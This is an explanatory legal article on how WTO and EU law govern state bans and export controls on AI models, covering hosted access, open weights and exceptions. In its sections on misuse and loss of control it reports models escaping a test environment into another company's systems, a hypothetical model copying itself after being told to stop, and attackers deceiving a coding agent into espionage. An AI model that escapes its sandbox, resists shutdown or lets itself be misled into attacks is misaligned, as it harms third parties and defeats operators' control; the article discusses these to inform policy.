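# Legal grounds for restricting AI models across borders

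## How a state can stop an AI model at its border, and what the law asks of it

States restrict AI models across borders by keeping foreign models out of their markets or by forbidding their own developers to serve foreigners. Both practices mainly concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. By one count, which National Law Review reported in July 2026, the United States and China control all 50 of the top-ranked foundation models, so almost every other country imports its frontier AI. In June 2026, a US order to cut off foreign nationals led one American developer to disable its two newest models for every customer worldwide, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

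International trade law and the free-movement law of the European Union (EU) limit both practices. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised one another access to their markets for many goods and services, and EU member states have promised one another much more. A restriction that would otherwise break these promises is lawful if the state has an accepted legal reason for it, called a justification. Most of the accepted justifications are old, such as protecting public morals or health. In *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, the legal scholar Anupam Chander accepts that the WTO agreements don't mention AI but argues that they still cover AI services. If he is right, a government that restricts a foreign model because it fears the model has to justify the restriction on grounds that negotiators wrote with other things in mind.

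### How a model crosses a border

The core of a model is its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers, which may be on another continent. Users send requests through an app or a website, or a company's software sends them through a programming interface (API), and the servers send back answers. The provider can therefore monitor use, refuse a request, close an account or withdraw from a whole country. Customers use the leading American models this way, and National Law Review points out that the US government can also increasingly set conditions on access or cut it off.

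The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, publishes the parameters for anyone to download. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that users can then run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it (train it further for their own tasks) within the terms of the licence. They do not necessarily receive the training data. After publication, the developer cannot recall the model. Once a copy is on a server in the importing country, nothing crosses the border when somebody uses it, so a border control cannot stop that use.

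A developer can also send a model's weights to a data centre abroad, where the developer or a cloud company serves local customers. For example, The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.AI offers its products through American cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services. To the customer, this looks like ordinary hosted access, but the legal position is different because the weights have left their country of origin and another state has authority over the servers that hold them.

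A Chinese draft of 16 October 2026 would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list and treat these routes differently. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites and apps, or technology that is already public. A company could therefore let foreigners use a model hosted in Shanghai without a licence, but would need one to put the same model on a rented server in Frankfurt. The Straits Times adds that a Chinese provider that owned the foreign servers could qualify for automatic licensing.

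The draft may still change, because the public consultation runs until 15 November, and its treatment of new open-weight releases is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that what counts as an export is less clear for a model than for a physical item such as an ingot of gallium. The commerce ministry's interim registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to publishing weights.

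### How a state can stop it

The simplest way for an importing state to restrict hosted access is to order network operators to block connections to the provider's addresses, though users can get around a block by routing their traffic through a third country. The state can also order app store operators to delist the provider's app, which stops new downloads but leaves the website and the API working. Both measures do little against open weights. To restrict those, the state has to forbid people on its territory from hosting, distributing or using the model, and then find the copies.

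A state can block a model less visibly by refusing to authorise it. Chander imagines a country that bars unlicensed medical diagnosis and has no procedure for licensing an AI. No foreign diagnostic model could lawfully enter that country, even if its legislature had never voted on AI. A government could keep out frontier models in the same way, by requiring approval before release and then withholding that approval.

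Some bans on AI models cover only a government's own purchases and use, and do not stop the models at the border. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security made public an order that federal civilian agencies remove the products of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and stop buying them. DeepSeek's models remain widely available in the United States, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*. Trade law has separate rules for what governments buy for themselves.

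A producing state can instead use export licensing, which forbids developers within its jurisdiction to supply foreigners unless an authority approves. The Chinese draft would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology of any model that passes one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ floating-point operations (a measure of computation) in training, two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on measures such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above the parameter threshold and, on current estimates, no released Chinese model above the computing threshold. Licensing can have a much wider effect than an import ban, which closes only one market, because a producing state that refuses a licence can keep a model out of every foreign market.

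### Catastrophic misuse and loss of control

Governments give two kinds of safety reason for such measures, catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. Loss of control means that a model acts outside its operators' instructions in ways they cannot reliably correct or stop, which can happen without anyone intending harm. China's commerce ministry gave both reasons for its draft. According to The Straits Times, it cited attacks by malicious actors on critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control.

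An electric kettle with a faulty handle scalds the person who bought it, in the country that allowed its import, and within a few months the safety authority has a record of injuries. The dangers of AI may differ in all three respects. The person harmed may not be the user, the harm may occur in a country that did not admit the model, and the authority may have no record of injuries to rely on.

With misuse, the customer causes the harm, and the victims may never have used the product. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey preprint, describes a smaller-scale case. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations, falsely presenting the work to it as defensive security testing. The agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign's tactical work.

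The harm may also fall outside the restricting state. A government that blocks hosted access stops people on its own territory from using the model, but an attacker elsewhere can still use it against that country. An export order may mainly protect people abroad, since a foreign attacker can choose targets anywhere. This raises the question of whose safety a state may invoke, which rarely comes up with ordinary products such as kettles.

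The harm a government fears may also never have happened. The espionage campaign achieved a small number of successful intrusions, far short of mass harm, so a government that fears worse has to argue from tests. In July 2026 British and American government institutes published such a test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, the model completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a corporate network once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten, but the testers had switched off those models' system-level safeguards. Such results are good evidence of what a model can do, but they give little idea of how often anybody would use it that way, or against whom.

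Evidence of loss of control is harder to interpret. In July 2026 the developer OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of what it believed was an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Much of the press said the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski disagree. They argue that the models did what the company had told them to do, which was to find complex paths through a computer system, and they blame the people who had reduced the safeguards and isolated the environment badly. Their point about blame is fair, but a government could still reasonably worry about a model that ends up inside another company's servers. Whether the episode counts as loss of control depends largely on whether operators' instructions include limits they never effectively set.

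### Breach first, justification second

A tribunal reviews a challenged restriction in two steps. It first decides whether the state has broken an obligation, and it considers the state's reasons only if it has. Chander gives an example under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), the WTO's treaty on services. A country that has promised foreign insurers access to its market bans all insurers from letting AI decide claims. The foreign insurers rely on AI more than their domestic competitors do. Their home state could argue that the ban amounts to a quota of zero, which the promise of market access rules out, and that it favours domestic firms.

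If the tribunal agrees, the country would then plead a justification such as privacy, public order or public morals. It could argue, for example, that having a machine refuse someone's claim offends human dignity. The other side would reply that a milder measure was available, such as Germany's rule, which permits automated insurance decisions but requires insurers to offer human review of negative ones. Even a necessary ban could fail if the country applied it in a way that discriminated arbitrarily between countries, or used it as a disguised restriction on trade.

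A state's good intentions do not prevent a breach of the market-access rule at the first step. A state that never promised market access in a sector does not have to justify keeping that market closed under the rule, even if its reasons are poor.

The reasons a state may plead at the second step depend on how the treaty sets them out. A closed list names every permitted ground, and any other reason fails, however sensible it is. An open category is a class of grounds that tribunals or states can extend, such as the "legitimate objectives" in some WTO rules. If a treaty's closed list contains only public morals and the protection of life and health, a state that bans the kettle because it scalds people can plead health. A state that bans it because it wastes electricity loses, and the tribunal doesn't need to measure the waste. Under an open category, that state could plead energy saving,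 and the dispute would then be about whether it needed a ban.

At first sight, a state seems able to restrict a model that might help someone build a biological weapon on the same ground as a kettle that scalds its user, the protection of life or health. Loss of control fits less easily into a closed list of permitted grounds, unless the state can present it as a threat to life or to another listed interest. Many trade agreements also have a separate exception for national security, with its own conditions.

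### The five questions

Any restriction on a model, from either end of the trade, raises the same five questions.

1. **Do the rules apply?** This depends on whether the model is a good or a service, and on what the state has promised. Chander thinks, for example, that a promise to open the market for data processing would probably not protect an AI that diagnoses patients, if the country had left medical services out. Within the EU, common legislation such as the AI Act may already have settled a matter that a national government wants to regulate.

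2. **Is the aim a permitted ground?** The tribunal has to identify the real aim as well as the stated one. China's commerce ministry called national security a pretext when it objected to the US order on DeepSeek, as Global Times' *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* reported, and any state that keeps out a foreign model can expect a similar reply.

3. **Is the measure necessary?** The necessity test, which EU lawyers call proportionality, concerns whether the measure serves its aim and whether a less restrictive one would do as well. For a hosted model, the alternatives might include filters on certain topics or identity checks for users.

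4. **Does the state apply it even-handedly?** Chander warns that heavier duties for foreign firms invite a charge of discrimination, and that a size threshold can have the same effect if all the local companies fall below it. He also sees honest reasons for extra scrutiny, because a system that learned from data in one country may fail in another. Volvo's animal-detection system at first failed to recognise kangaroos.

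5. **Has the state proved the danger?** A danger claim is a state's assertion that a model poses a risk serious enough to restrict it. Against it stands a safety claim, in which the developer or another state asserts that the model, with its safeguards, is acceptably safe. Often nobody independent has verified either. Interests complicate both: Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some developers' announcements about how dangerous their models are serve partly to attract attention and capital, so even a developer's own warning is weaker evidence than it looks.

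### Three standard cases

Three hypothetical cases cover the main combinations of route and danger.

| Case | Restriction | Danger claim | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted-model ban | A state blocks hosted access to a foreign model | The model may help users make a biological weapon | A user of the service |
| Open-weights ban | A state forbids distribution of a foreign open-weight model | In tests, the model acted outside its instructions | The model itself, on anyone's machine |
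| Export order | A state forbids its own developer to give foreigners access to a model | The model can carry out cyber-attacks | A foreign user, against targets in any country |

In all three the feared harm has not yet occurred, and the developer answers with a safety claim that no independent body has checked.

The cases differ in what the developer can still do. Under the hosted-model ban, the developer keeps the weights, so it can offer to filter requests about biology or to admit only users it has vetted. The developer of an open-weight model cannot add a filter to copies that people have already downloaded, so whoever runs those copies must take any milder precaution. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot, in its release notes for Kimi K3, warns that the model may make unexpected decisions when it meets ambiguity and advises users to set explicit limits where an application needs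 them. Under the export order, countries that want the model are the ones complaining, and the restricting state is best placed to obtain the developer's test results.

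## Is a model a good or a service? Which rules apply

WTO law has separate treaties for goods and services. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods, a member may not ban the import or export of a product unless an exception applies. Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), access to a service sector depends on what the member has promised. A government that blocks a foreign model therefore needs an exception if the model is a good, but may not need one if the model is a service in a sector the government hasn't promised to open.

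Classification also affects which justifications the government can plead. GATT and GATS have separate closed lists of exceptions. Rules on the characteristics of goods, such as a safety standard for kettles, also come under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), which has an open list of legitimate objectives.

IISD's *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence* treats classification as a familiar problem that AI has revived. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the Journal of World Trade, says the classification of generative AI is unresolved and calls the choice strategic because it shapes how far national rules may diverge. The article rejects a general "goods" classification as legally and strategically untenable and bases its analysis on services law. Services law is a sensible default for the way most customers use frontier models, but it is less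 convincing for weights that a user downloads and keeps.

### What the customer receives

Hosted access is the easiest to classify because it is a service on almost any view. The customer gets answers, much as a client abroad would from a translation bureau, and receives nothing that can run without the provider. The servers are goods, but they don't cross the border.

When a model is embedded in a device such as a car, customs officers classify the device the same way whatever software it runs. If a state bans the car because of its driving model, it is banning a product, so GATT applies. If the state instead sets requirements for how the driving model must perform, those requirements are probably a product rule under the TBT Agreement. The World Economic Forum's *Why AI is the new frontier global trade must learn to cross* (2024) suggests that the WTO's TBT committee may need a wider scope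 to deal with barriers that AI causes.

A physical carrier may not settle every case, though. In *China–Publications and Audiovisual Products*, a dispute the United States brought over China's controls on foreign media, China argued that its film rules regulated content and services, not goods. The tribunal still applied China's promises on trade in goods to those rules. Roessler's *Appellate Body Ruling in China–Publications and Audiovisual Products* discusses other commentators' worry that, under this reasoning, a tribunal would find a good wherever it sees tangible material, even in a paper lottery ticket. By that logic, a disk that holds a model's weights is a good even if the state objects only to what is on it. Both treaties can also apply to one transaction, for instance when a manufacturer sells a robot together with a subscription to a model on its servers.

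Downloaded weights are the contested case. They resemble goods because the user receives a complete copy that works without the supplier, exactly as a copy on a disk would. But GATT developed around tangible things, and a download does not pass through customs. A ban on open weights also tends to restrict hosting and distribution, which are services even if the file is not. The argument that freely published weights are neither goods nor services, because nobody sells anything, looks weak under GATS, whose definition of trade refers to the supply of a service and does not mention a price.

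### The steps under GATS

GATS applies to any measure "affecting trade in services", a phrase that WTO tribunals read broadly. *Export Policies and the General Agreement on Trade in Services* (Adlung, 2014), a WTO working paper that gives the author's own views, explains how the treaty works once it applies to a measure.

The treaty divides trade in services into four modes of supply, and a model can be supplied through any of them. When a user in Brazil sends a prompt to a server in Oregon, the provider supplies the service across the border (mode 1). If the Brazilian uses the model while visiting the United States, that is consumption abroad (mode 2). A Brazilian subsidiary that runs the model in a local data centre is a commercial presence (mode 3), and engineers who fly in to install it come under the presence of natural persons (mode 4). A state can make different commitments for each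 mode. The World Economic Forum points out that when the mode is unclear, the state's obligations are unclear too.

Most-favoured-nation treatment binds a WTO member even in service sectors where it has made no commitments. The member must treat services and suppliers from any other member no less favourably than like services and suppliers from any other country. A ban on Chinese models alone is therefore open to challenge in any sector, unless the state listed an exemption when it joined. Banning all foreign models would not breach this rule, though it might breach others.

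Each member's schedule lists the sectors it has opened and its promises on market access and national treatment in each. For every listed sector and mode of supply, the member writes "none" if it keeps no limits, "unbound" if it promises nothing, or a description of the limits it keeps. A market access promise rules out six types of restriction, including quotas on suppliers or output. In *US–Gambling*, a total ban on online betting counted as a quota of zero. A national treatment promise forbids measures that make the conditions of competition worse for foreign suppliers than for domestic ones.

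Adlung reports that WTO members have on average made commitments in no more than a third of the roughly 160 services sectors, though developed countries and recent members average about two-thirds. In a sample of sectors, around a third of the entries for mode 1 (cross-border supply) were unbound, meaning the member made no commitment, compared with almost none for mode 3 (commercial presence). A foreign developer that opens a local subsidiary is therefore more likely to have a treaty right than one that serves the same customers from abroad.

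The next difficulty is deciding which service category covers a model. Most schedules follow a 1991 classification that still has an entry for fax services. Peng's *Data-Driven Platform as Service* describes a long argument over whether Google's search engine belongs under data processing, online information retrieval, databases, advertising or something else, and concludes that it fits none of them perfectly. When the United States moved against TikTok and WeChat in 2020, China claimed that American commitments in five areas, from advertising to telecommunications, covered the two apps.

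A general-purpose model is even harder to classify, since it may translate a letter, write software and interpret an X-ray for the same customer. Computer services are the most promising heading for hosted access. Chander counts at least 77 countries with commitments on data processing, though some commitments cover only part of that category. Running a customer's text through a model and returning the result is data processing in the ordinary sense. A defending state would answer that this reading would make nearly every online service data processing, including services the state left out of its schedule.

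### Old commitments and new technology

The wording may fit, but negotiators wrote most of it before anyone sold a generative model. The leading precedent comes from another part of *China–Publications*. China had opened "Sound recording distribution services" to foreign participation, but it barred foreign-invested companies from distributing music electronically while allowing Chinese companies to do so.

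China argued that the entry covered physical recordings such as CDs. It said that online music services had started in China only in the early 2000s, and that a tribunal should not retroactively commit a country to something it had never offered. Members that wanted access to the new market should negotiate for it. The United States replied that the internet was merely a new way to deliver an existing service. Under China's reading, members would have to renegotiate their schedules every time the technology changed.

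The panel first consulted dictionaries and found that "recording" could mean the recorded content, whatever the medium, and that "distribution" could extend to intangible things. It then checked this reading against the rest of China's schedule, the purpose of GATS and the negotiating documents. On appeal in 2009, the WTO Appellate Body upheld the result but cautioned that dictionaries alone cannot settle what a treaty means. Peng explains that it relied on members undertaking these obligations for an indefinite period, and that it found China's terms generic enough that what they cover could change over time. Chander notes that it did not matter whether electronic distribution was feasible when China joined the WTO.

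The panel in *US–Gambling* had reached a similar position through the principle of technological neutrality, under which a commitment covers every means of delivery, including the internet, unless the member has excluded some of them. The United States did not appeal this point, so the Appellate Body never reviewed it.

These rulings may not extend to generative AI, because what the customer gets may be new, whereas a downloaded song is the same song the shop sold on disc. Peng asks how a tribunal could distinguish a new way of supplying a service from a new service, and warns that, at the extreme, commitments would extend to each new generation of technology. Taiwan's 2002 commitment on "Cellular Mobile Phone Services", made with 2G networks in mind, would then cover 5G and everything after it. Chander cites a 2015 WTO working paper that records the opposite extreme, the view that a commitment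 excludes any service its drafters did not foresee. Soprana (2022), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, finds that AI-specific policies come under GATS to the extent that they affect trade in services, but that the technology's nature leaves some uncertainty about how rules from the early 1990s apply.

The precedent is therefore strongest where a model performs a service already listed in the schedule. A state that has opened translation to foreign suppliers will struggle to exclude a foreign model that translates. A complaining state has a weaker claim if it argues that the general-purpose model is itself the service, because that argument depends on a broad reading of data processing that no ruling described here has tested.

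### The gap on the export side

The difference between goods and services is sharper when a state restricts exports than when it restricts imports. Article XI of GATT prohibits restrictions on exports as well as imports, other than duties, taxes and similar charges. A state may depart from this rule to prevent a critical shortage of an essential product, but that exception is of little use to a government worried about cyber-attacks.

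Adlung finds no equivalent article in GATS. The treaty covers exports, because its definitions of the four modes do not specify a direction, but its main obligations do not protect them as such. The wording supports him, since the articles on most-favoured-nation treatment and market access both protect "services and service suppliers of any other Member". For the United States, an American developer that serves Brazil from Oregon is not a supplier of another member. The United States can therefore forbid it from doing so without breaching either article, even if it has made a full commitment in the sector. It can also allow exports to Japan while forbidding them to Brazil. The most-favoured-nation rule in GATT, by contrast, covers exports as well as imports.

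Two panel rulings limit the gap. In *Mexico–Telecoms* (2004) and *China–Electronic Payment Services* (2012), the panels held that a commitment on commercial presence (mode 3) also lets a foreign company serve customers abroad from its base in the host country. The second panel used data processing as an example. Suppose a French company runs a model from data centres in Virginia, and the United States has made a full mode 3 commitment that covers it. A US order to stop serving customers abroad could breach the company's right of market access, although the same order to an American developer would not. Adlung reads the two rulings as confirming that a state may restrict exports by its own suppliers.

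A foreign-owned software firm in the exporting state might have a separate argument if an order takes a model away from it but not from its local rivals. If the state promised national treatment in the firm's sector, the firm could claim that the order changed the conditions of competition to its disadvantage. This argument concerns only the firm's business inside the exporting state and would not help customers abroad.

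The stricter rule for goods could still apply to model weights. If weights are goods, the licence requirement in the Chinese draft is an export restriction under GATT Article XI, and China would have to justify it. If transferring weights is a service, China could probably impose the requirement on its own developers without giving any reason. Classifying weights as goods would also make it harder for other countries to block imports of open-weight models.

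### The same question in the European Union

EU law leaves less room for a commercial model to fall between categories. The treaties guarantee free movement of goods and freedom to provide services between member states. The European Court of Justice explained in *Fidium Finanz AG v Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht* (2006) that services are whatever the other freedoms do not govern, so that all economic activity falls under one of them.

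Many online services are also "information society services" under the E-Commerce Directive, which strengthens their right to operate across member states. Whether a service qualifies depends on the business as a whole. Peng contrasts Airbnb, which the Court treated as an information society service, with Uber, which it treated as a transport service because the app was an integral part of a ride whose conditions Uber largely controlled. A general chatbot looks more like Airbnb in this respect, but a model that drives a robotaxi would probably fall under transport law, as Uber did.

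The most useful judgment on downloads is *The Software Incubator Ltd v Computer Associates (UK) Ltd* (2021). Computer Associates sold downloadable software for managing applications in data centres and used The Software Incubator to find customers. When Computer Associates ended the contract, The Software Incubator claimed compensation under an EU directive that protects people who negotiate the "sale of goods". An English court awarded it £475,000. The Court of Appeal reversed the award, holding that downloaded software is not goods, and the UK Supreme Court referred the question to the EU Court of Justice.

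The European Court of Justice agreed with the agent's reading. It defined goods as products that can be valued in money and can be the subject of commercial transactions. Software meets that definition, and a download is functionally equivalent to a disk. The Court added that a customer who pays for a copy and receives a perpetual licence effectively becomes the owner of that copy, which makes the transaction a sale.

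The judgment, however, interprets a single directive and rests partly on that directive's aim of protecting agents. It also concerns a paid-for copy with a perpetual licence, whereas anyone can download open weights for free. This second difference may matter less than it seems, because the Court needed the payment and the licence to find a *sale*. To count as *goods*, a product need only be capable of being traded. The Court took that definition from an earlier free-movement case about Greece's ban on electronic games. Model weights have obvious commercial value even when a developer gives them away, so the distributor of an open-weight model has a respectable argument, but not a settled right, under the free movement of goods.

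The rest of *Fidium Finanz* illustrates a more basic obstacle for foreign developers of hosted models. A Swiss company offered small loans through a website run from Switzerland, and about 90 per cent of its lending went to people in Germany. It had no German authorisation, and the German regulator ordered it to stop. The Court held that the freedom to provide services belongs to nationals of member states, so a company established outside the EU cannot rely on it. The company argued instead from the free movement of capital, which extends to non-member countries, but the Court treated the German rule as one about services. Germany could keep its authorisation requirement, according to the Court's press release, *Community law does not preclude the requirement of prior authorisation* (2006).

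An American or Chinese developer that serves Germany through an API is in much the same position as the Swiss lender. It would have to rely on its home government to invoke WTO law, or operate through a company established in a member state. Under the EU treaties, by contrast, goods from outside the Union can move freely between member states once the importer has completed the formalities and paid any duties. This rule covers a robot with a model inside it, but nobody completes import formalities for a download, so it is unclear how foreign weights would qualify even if they are goods.

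EU law at least partly closes the GATS export gap between member states. The Court of Justice has allowed a provider to challenge its home state's rules that kept it from serving customers elsewhere in the EU.

| Case | WTO rules | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted-model ban | GATS, usually mode 1. Most-favoured-nation treatment applies in any event; market access and national treatment apply only if the state's schedule covers the service, most plausibly as data processing. | Services, probably an information society service. A developer established outside the EU cannot invoke the freedom; one established in another member state can. |
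| Open-weights ban | Unsettled. GATS if the ban concerns a distribution service; GATT, and TBT for product rules, if the weights are goods. The case for goods is strongest when they arrive on a disk or in a device. | Arguably goods, by extension from *Computer Associates*. It is unclear how a download from outside the EU enters free circulation. |
| Export order | For hosted access, GATS applies but probably leaves the state free to restrict its own developer. A foreign-owned supplier with mode 3 rights may have a claim. If the order also covers weights, and weights are goods, GATT Article XI forbids it unless the state can justify it. | A developer can challenge its home state's order so far as it blocks customers in other member states. The freedom to provide services does not cover customers outside the EU. |

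## Closed lists in WTO law: public morals, public order, life, health and safety

A state whose restriction breaches GATT or GATS can try to justify it under the general exceptions in Article XX of GATT for goods and Article XIV of GATS for services. The trade lawyer Joost Pauwelyn calls the grounds in these articles and in the security exceptions an "exhaustive list". A government that blocks a model therefore has to tie its concern to one of the listed interests. Negotiators settled the GATT list in 1947 and the GATS list in the early 1990s, and neither mentions computers.

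### What the lists contain

Both articles open with the clause against arbitrary discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade, then list the permitted grounds. GATT has ten, several of them irrelevant to AI, such as trade in gold and silver. The table shows the grounds a government might invoke to ban a model. The GATT text comes from the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, and the GATS text from the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*. Each ground in the table also requires the measure to be "necessary", a condition with its own case law.

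| Ground | GATT Article XX (goods) | GATS Article XIV (services) |
|---|---|---|
| Public morals | Item (a) | Item (a) |
| Public order | Not listed | Item (a), with a threshold in a footnote |
| Human, animal or plant life or health | Item (b) | Item (b) |
| Compliance with domestic laws | Item (d) | Item (c), with laws on safety among the examples |

The public order exception applies only to services, and a footnote limits it to cases of a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to one of the fundamental interests of society. Either "public morals" in GATT already included public order in 1947 and the GATS negotiators merely spelled it out, or they added a new ground that does not apply to goods. The panel in *US–Gambling* treated the two terms as distinct but accepted that they overlap where they protect similar values. If open weights are goods, a state that bans them may have no public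 order defence.

Delimatsis and Gargne's *General exceptions under the GATS* (2020) lists safety with public health and public order among the interests that compete with trade, but GATS protects safety only indirectly. It allows measures necessary to secure compliance with domestic laws, such as those on safety, but has no exception for measures "necessary to protect safety". Mishra's *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* (2021) sets out the conditions for privacy laws, which appear in the same item. The state must have a domestic law, the law must be consistent with WTO rules, and the measure must be necessary to secure compliance with it.

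Suppose a country requires every developer, domestic or foreign, to pass a biosecurity test before releasing a model. If a foreign provider refuses the test and the country blocks its model, the country can plead this item. If a government has no such law and simply announces that a foreign model is unsafe, it has nothing to enforce. The law should also set a condition that developers can meet, because a flat prohibition might itself breach a market access commitment, in which case it could not justify the block. International agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention don't count until the state has made them part of its domestic law, because the Appellate Body held in *Mexico–Soft Drinks* that "laws and regulations" means domestic ones.

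The compliance item in GATT works the same way, though safety is not among its examples. Both treaties introduce their examples with "including", so laws on other subjects can also qualify. Compliance is therefore the least closed item on either list, since a legislature can respond to a new danger by passing a new law.

### How tribunals have defined public morals

In *US–Gambling*, Antigua and Barbuda, home to about a hundred licensed internet gambling companies, challenged American laws that stopped those companies from serving customers in the United States. Antigua first challenged the "total prohibition" that the laws together produced. According to the Appellate Body's report, *United States – Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* (2005), the panel required Antigua to identify particular laws, and examined three federal and eight state laws. The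 Appellate Body upheld this approach in its *Findings and Conclusions*. A state that challenges a ban on a hosted model will likewise have to identify the order or statute that imposes it, because showing that the model is unavailable will not be enough.

The United States defended its federal laws as protection against money laundering, organised crime, fraud and gambling by children. The panel defined public morals as "standards of right and wrong conduct" that a community or nation maintains, and accepted that these standards vary with a society's social, cultural, ethical and religious values. It took public order to mean preserving the fundamental interests reflected in a society's law and public policy. Those interests could concern law, security or morality.

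The panel found that the American concerns fell within item (a). Antigua objected on appeal that the panel had never decided whether the threat met the threshold in the footnote. The Appellate Body held that the panel did not need to make a separate finding, because it had included the threshold in its definition of public order. The footnote is therefore easier to satisfy in practice than its wording suggests, at least where the interest is as familiar as crime prevention.

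The United States still lost part of the case. The Appellate Body considered the federal laws necessary but found that the United States had not shown it applied them even-handedly, because a statute on horse racing appeared to let American companies take remote bets. The two governments then disagreed about whether the United States had complied, and the US Trade Representative's page on the dispute still lists it as pending.

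*EC–Seal Products* extended the same definition to a moral concern about animals. The EU had banned the import and sale of seal products, with exceptions including products from hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities, according to the WTO's summary *EC – Seal Products* (2021). Canada and Norway complained, and the EU's main defence was that its citizens thought the suffering of seals in commercial hunts was wrong.

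The panel first examined whether this concern really existed in the EU, and then whether it was a moral one by the EU's own scale of values. According to Shang and Du's *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, it looked at the text, history and design of the ban, other EU and national laws, recommendations from international organisations and, to a limited extent, a public survey. The concern was also older than the dispute, as a 1983 directive had already prohibited trade in the skins of harp and hooded seal pups, according to ALAW's *The trade in Seal Products and the WTO* (2023).

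On appeal in 2014, Canada argued that the EU tolerated comparable suffering in its slaughterhouses and in hunts on land. The Appellate Body rejected the argument. As Mishra summarises the ruling, a state may protect the same moral concern at different levels. The tribunal need not identify the exact content of the moral standard or a specific risk to it. The EU still failed under the opening clause, because it had applied the Inuit exception in a way that favoured Greenland over Canada.

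A government with weak evidence of danger benefits from not having to show a risk under the morals exception. Scientific evidence can support or refute a claimed threat to life or health, but the Appellate Body thought that risk assessment methods were of little help with morals. Evidence still matters at the next stage. If the moral objection is that a model helps people make weapons, and tests show that it cannot, a ban contributes little to the moral aim.

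### Biological weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control

The hosted-model ban fits the life and health item easily, because the feared harm is illness and death, which both lists have always covered. A criminal would have to use the model to cause that harm, but the treaty does not require the imported product to do the harm itself. In *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* (2007), Brazil kept out retreaded tyres because they wear out sooner than new ones, and discarded tyres collect water in which mosquitoes breed and spread dengue. The tribunals accepted that aim under the life and health item, although the ban later failed under the opening clause. In *US–Gambling*, some of the feared harm also came from criminals who would use the service. A state could plead public order and public morals in the alternative, but it would hardly need them if it could show a credible biological danger.

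Whether a state can invoke the protection of life or health against cyber-attacks depends on the target. An attack that shuts down a hospital or cuts off heating in winter threatens lives. A state that fears attacks on bank accounts or a land registry needs another ground, because those attacks don't threaten lives. For services, it can plead public order, since working payment, power and communications systems are clearly a fundamental interest of society.

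The state that issued the export order probably needs a justification only for weights that count as goods, and the list of exceptions for goods does not include public order. The state could instead cite attacks that endanger life, or it could follow Colombia, which defended a tariff on textiles as a measure against money laundering. The panel in *Colombia–Textiles* accepted that aim under public morals, so preventing serious crime can be a moral concern in trade in goods too.

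Loss of control is harder to match to a ground on either list because it describes how a model behaves, not whom it harms. Suppose that in a test the foreign open-weight model copied itself to another server after its operator had told it to stop. The government that wants to ban it has to identify the harm that could result. If such a model might interfere with medical equipment or a power grid, the ground is life or health. If it might run up cloud bills or delete a company's files, the interest is property, which neither list names.

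For services, the state could argue that models threaten public order when they enter other people's computers without permission. The Hugging Face episode would support this argument because it involved a real company's systems. The state would still need to explain why one intrusion, or one test result, is a serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. If the weights are goods, the state cannot invoke public order and would have to rely on life, health or morals, or on the enforcement of a domestic law.

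Of these options, a domestic law looks the most practical for addressing loss of control. A legislature could require operators to be able to shut down any model they run, and the state could then exclude any model, foreign or domestic, that fails a shutdown test. The state's lawyers would no longer have to present a model's disobedience as a moral or medical problem, but they would still have to show that the law itself complies with trade rules and that exclusion is necessary to enforce it.

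| Danger | Life or health | Public order (services only) | Public morals | Compliance with a domestic law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon | Direct fit | Good fit | Plausible | Available if a law regulates such assistance |
| Cyber-attack | Only attacks that endanger people | Best fit | Arguable, as crime prevention | Available if a law regulates such capabilities |
| Loss of control | Only if the state shows how people would be harmed | Possible, if the state names a fundamental interest | Untested | Available if a law requires, for example, reliable shutdown |

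### Can old words cover new harms?

Several of the weaker entries in this table depend on an evolutionary interpretation, in which a tribunal gives a treaty's words their present meaning even if the negotiators had something narrower in mind. Mishra argues for reading the GATS exceptions this way in a chapter on data ethics, a term that covers privacy, the accountability of algorithms and design that respects human rights. The chapter's nearest example to a ban on an AI model is a ban on commercial facial recognition software.

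1. The meaning of some treaty terms can change with time. In *US–Shrimp* (1998) the Appellate Body read "exhaustible natural resources" to include living creatures such as sea turtles, although the phrase may bring minerals to mind.
2. "Public morals" is such a term, because the standards it refers to themselves vary with time and place.
3. Each state defines those standards for its own society and decides how strictly to protect them.
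4. Tribunals have already accepted concerns well beyond traditional vice, including animal welfare, money laundering and a Brazilian policy to narrow the digital divide.
5. Many societies now regard the way algorithms treat people as a moral or public order matter, as their laws and international declarations show.
6. Restrictions that address this concern can therefore fall within the list, subject to the necessity test and the opening clause.

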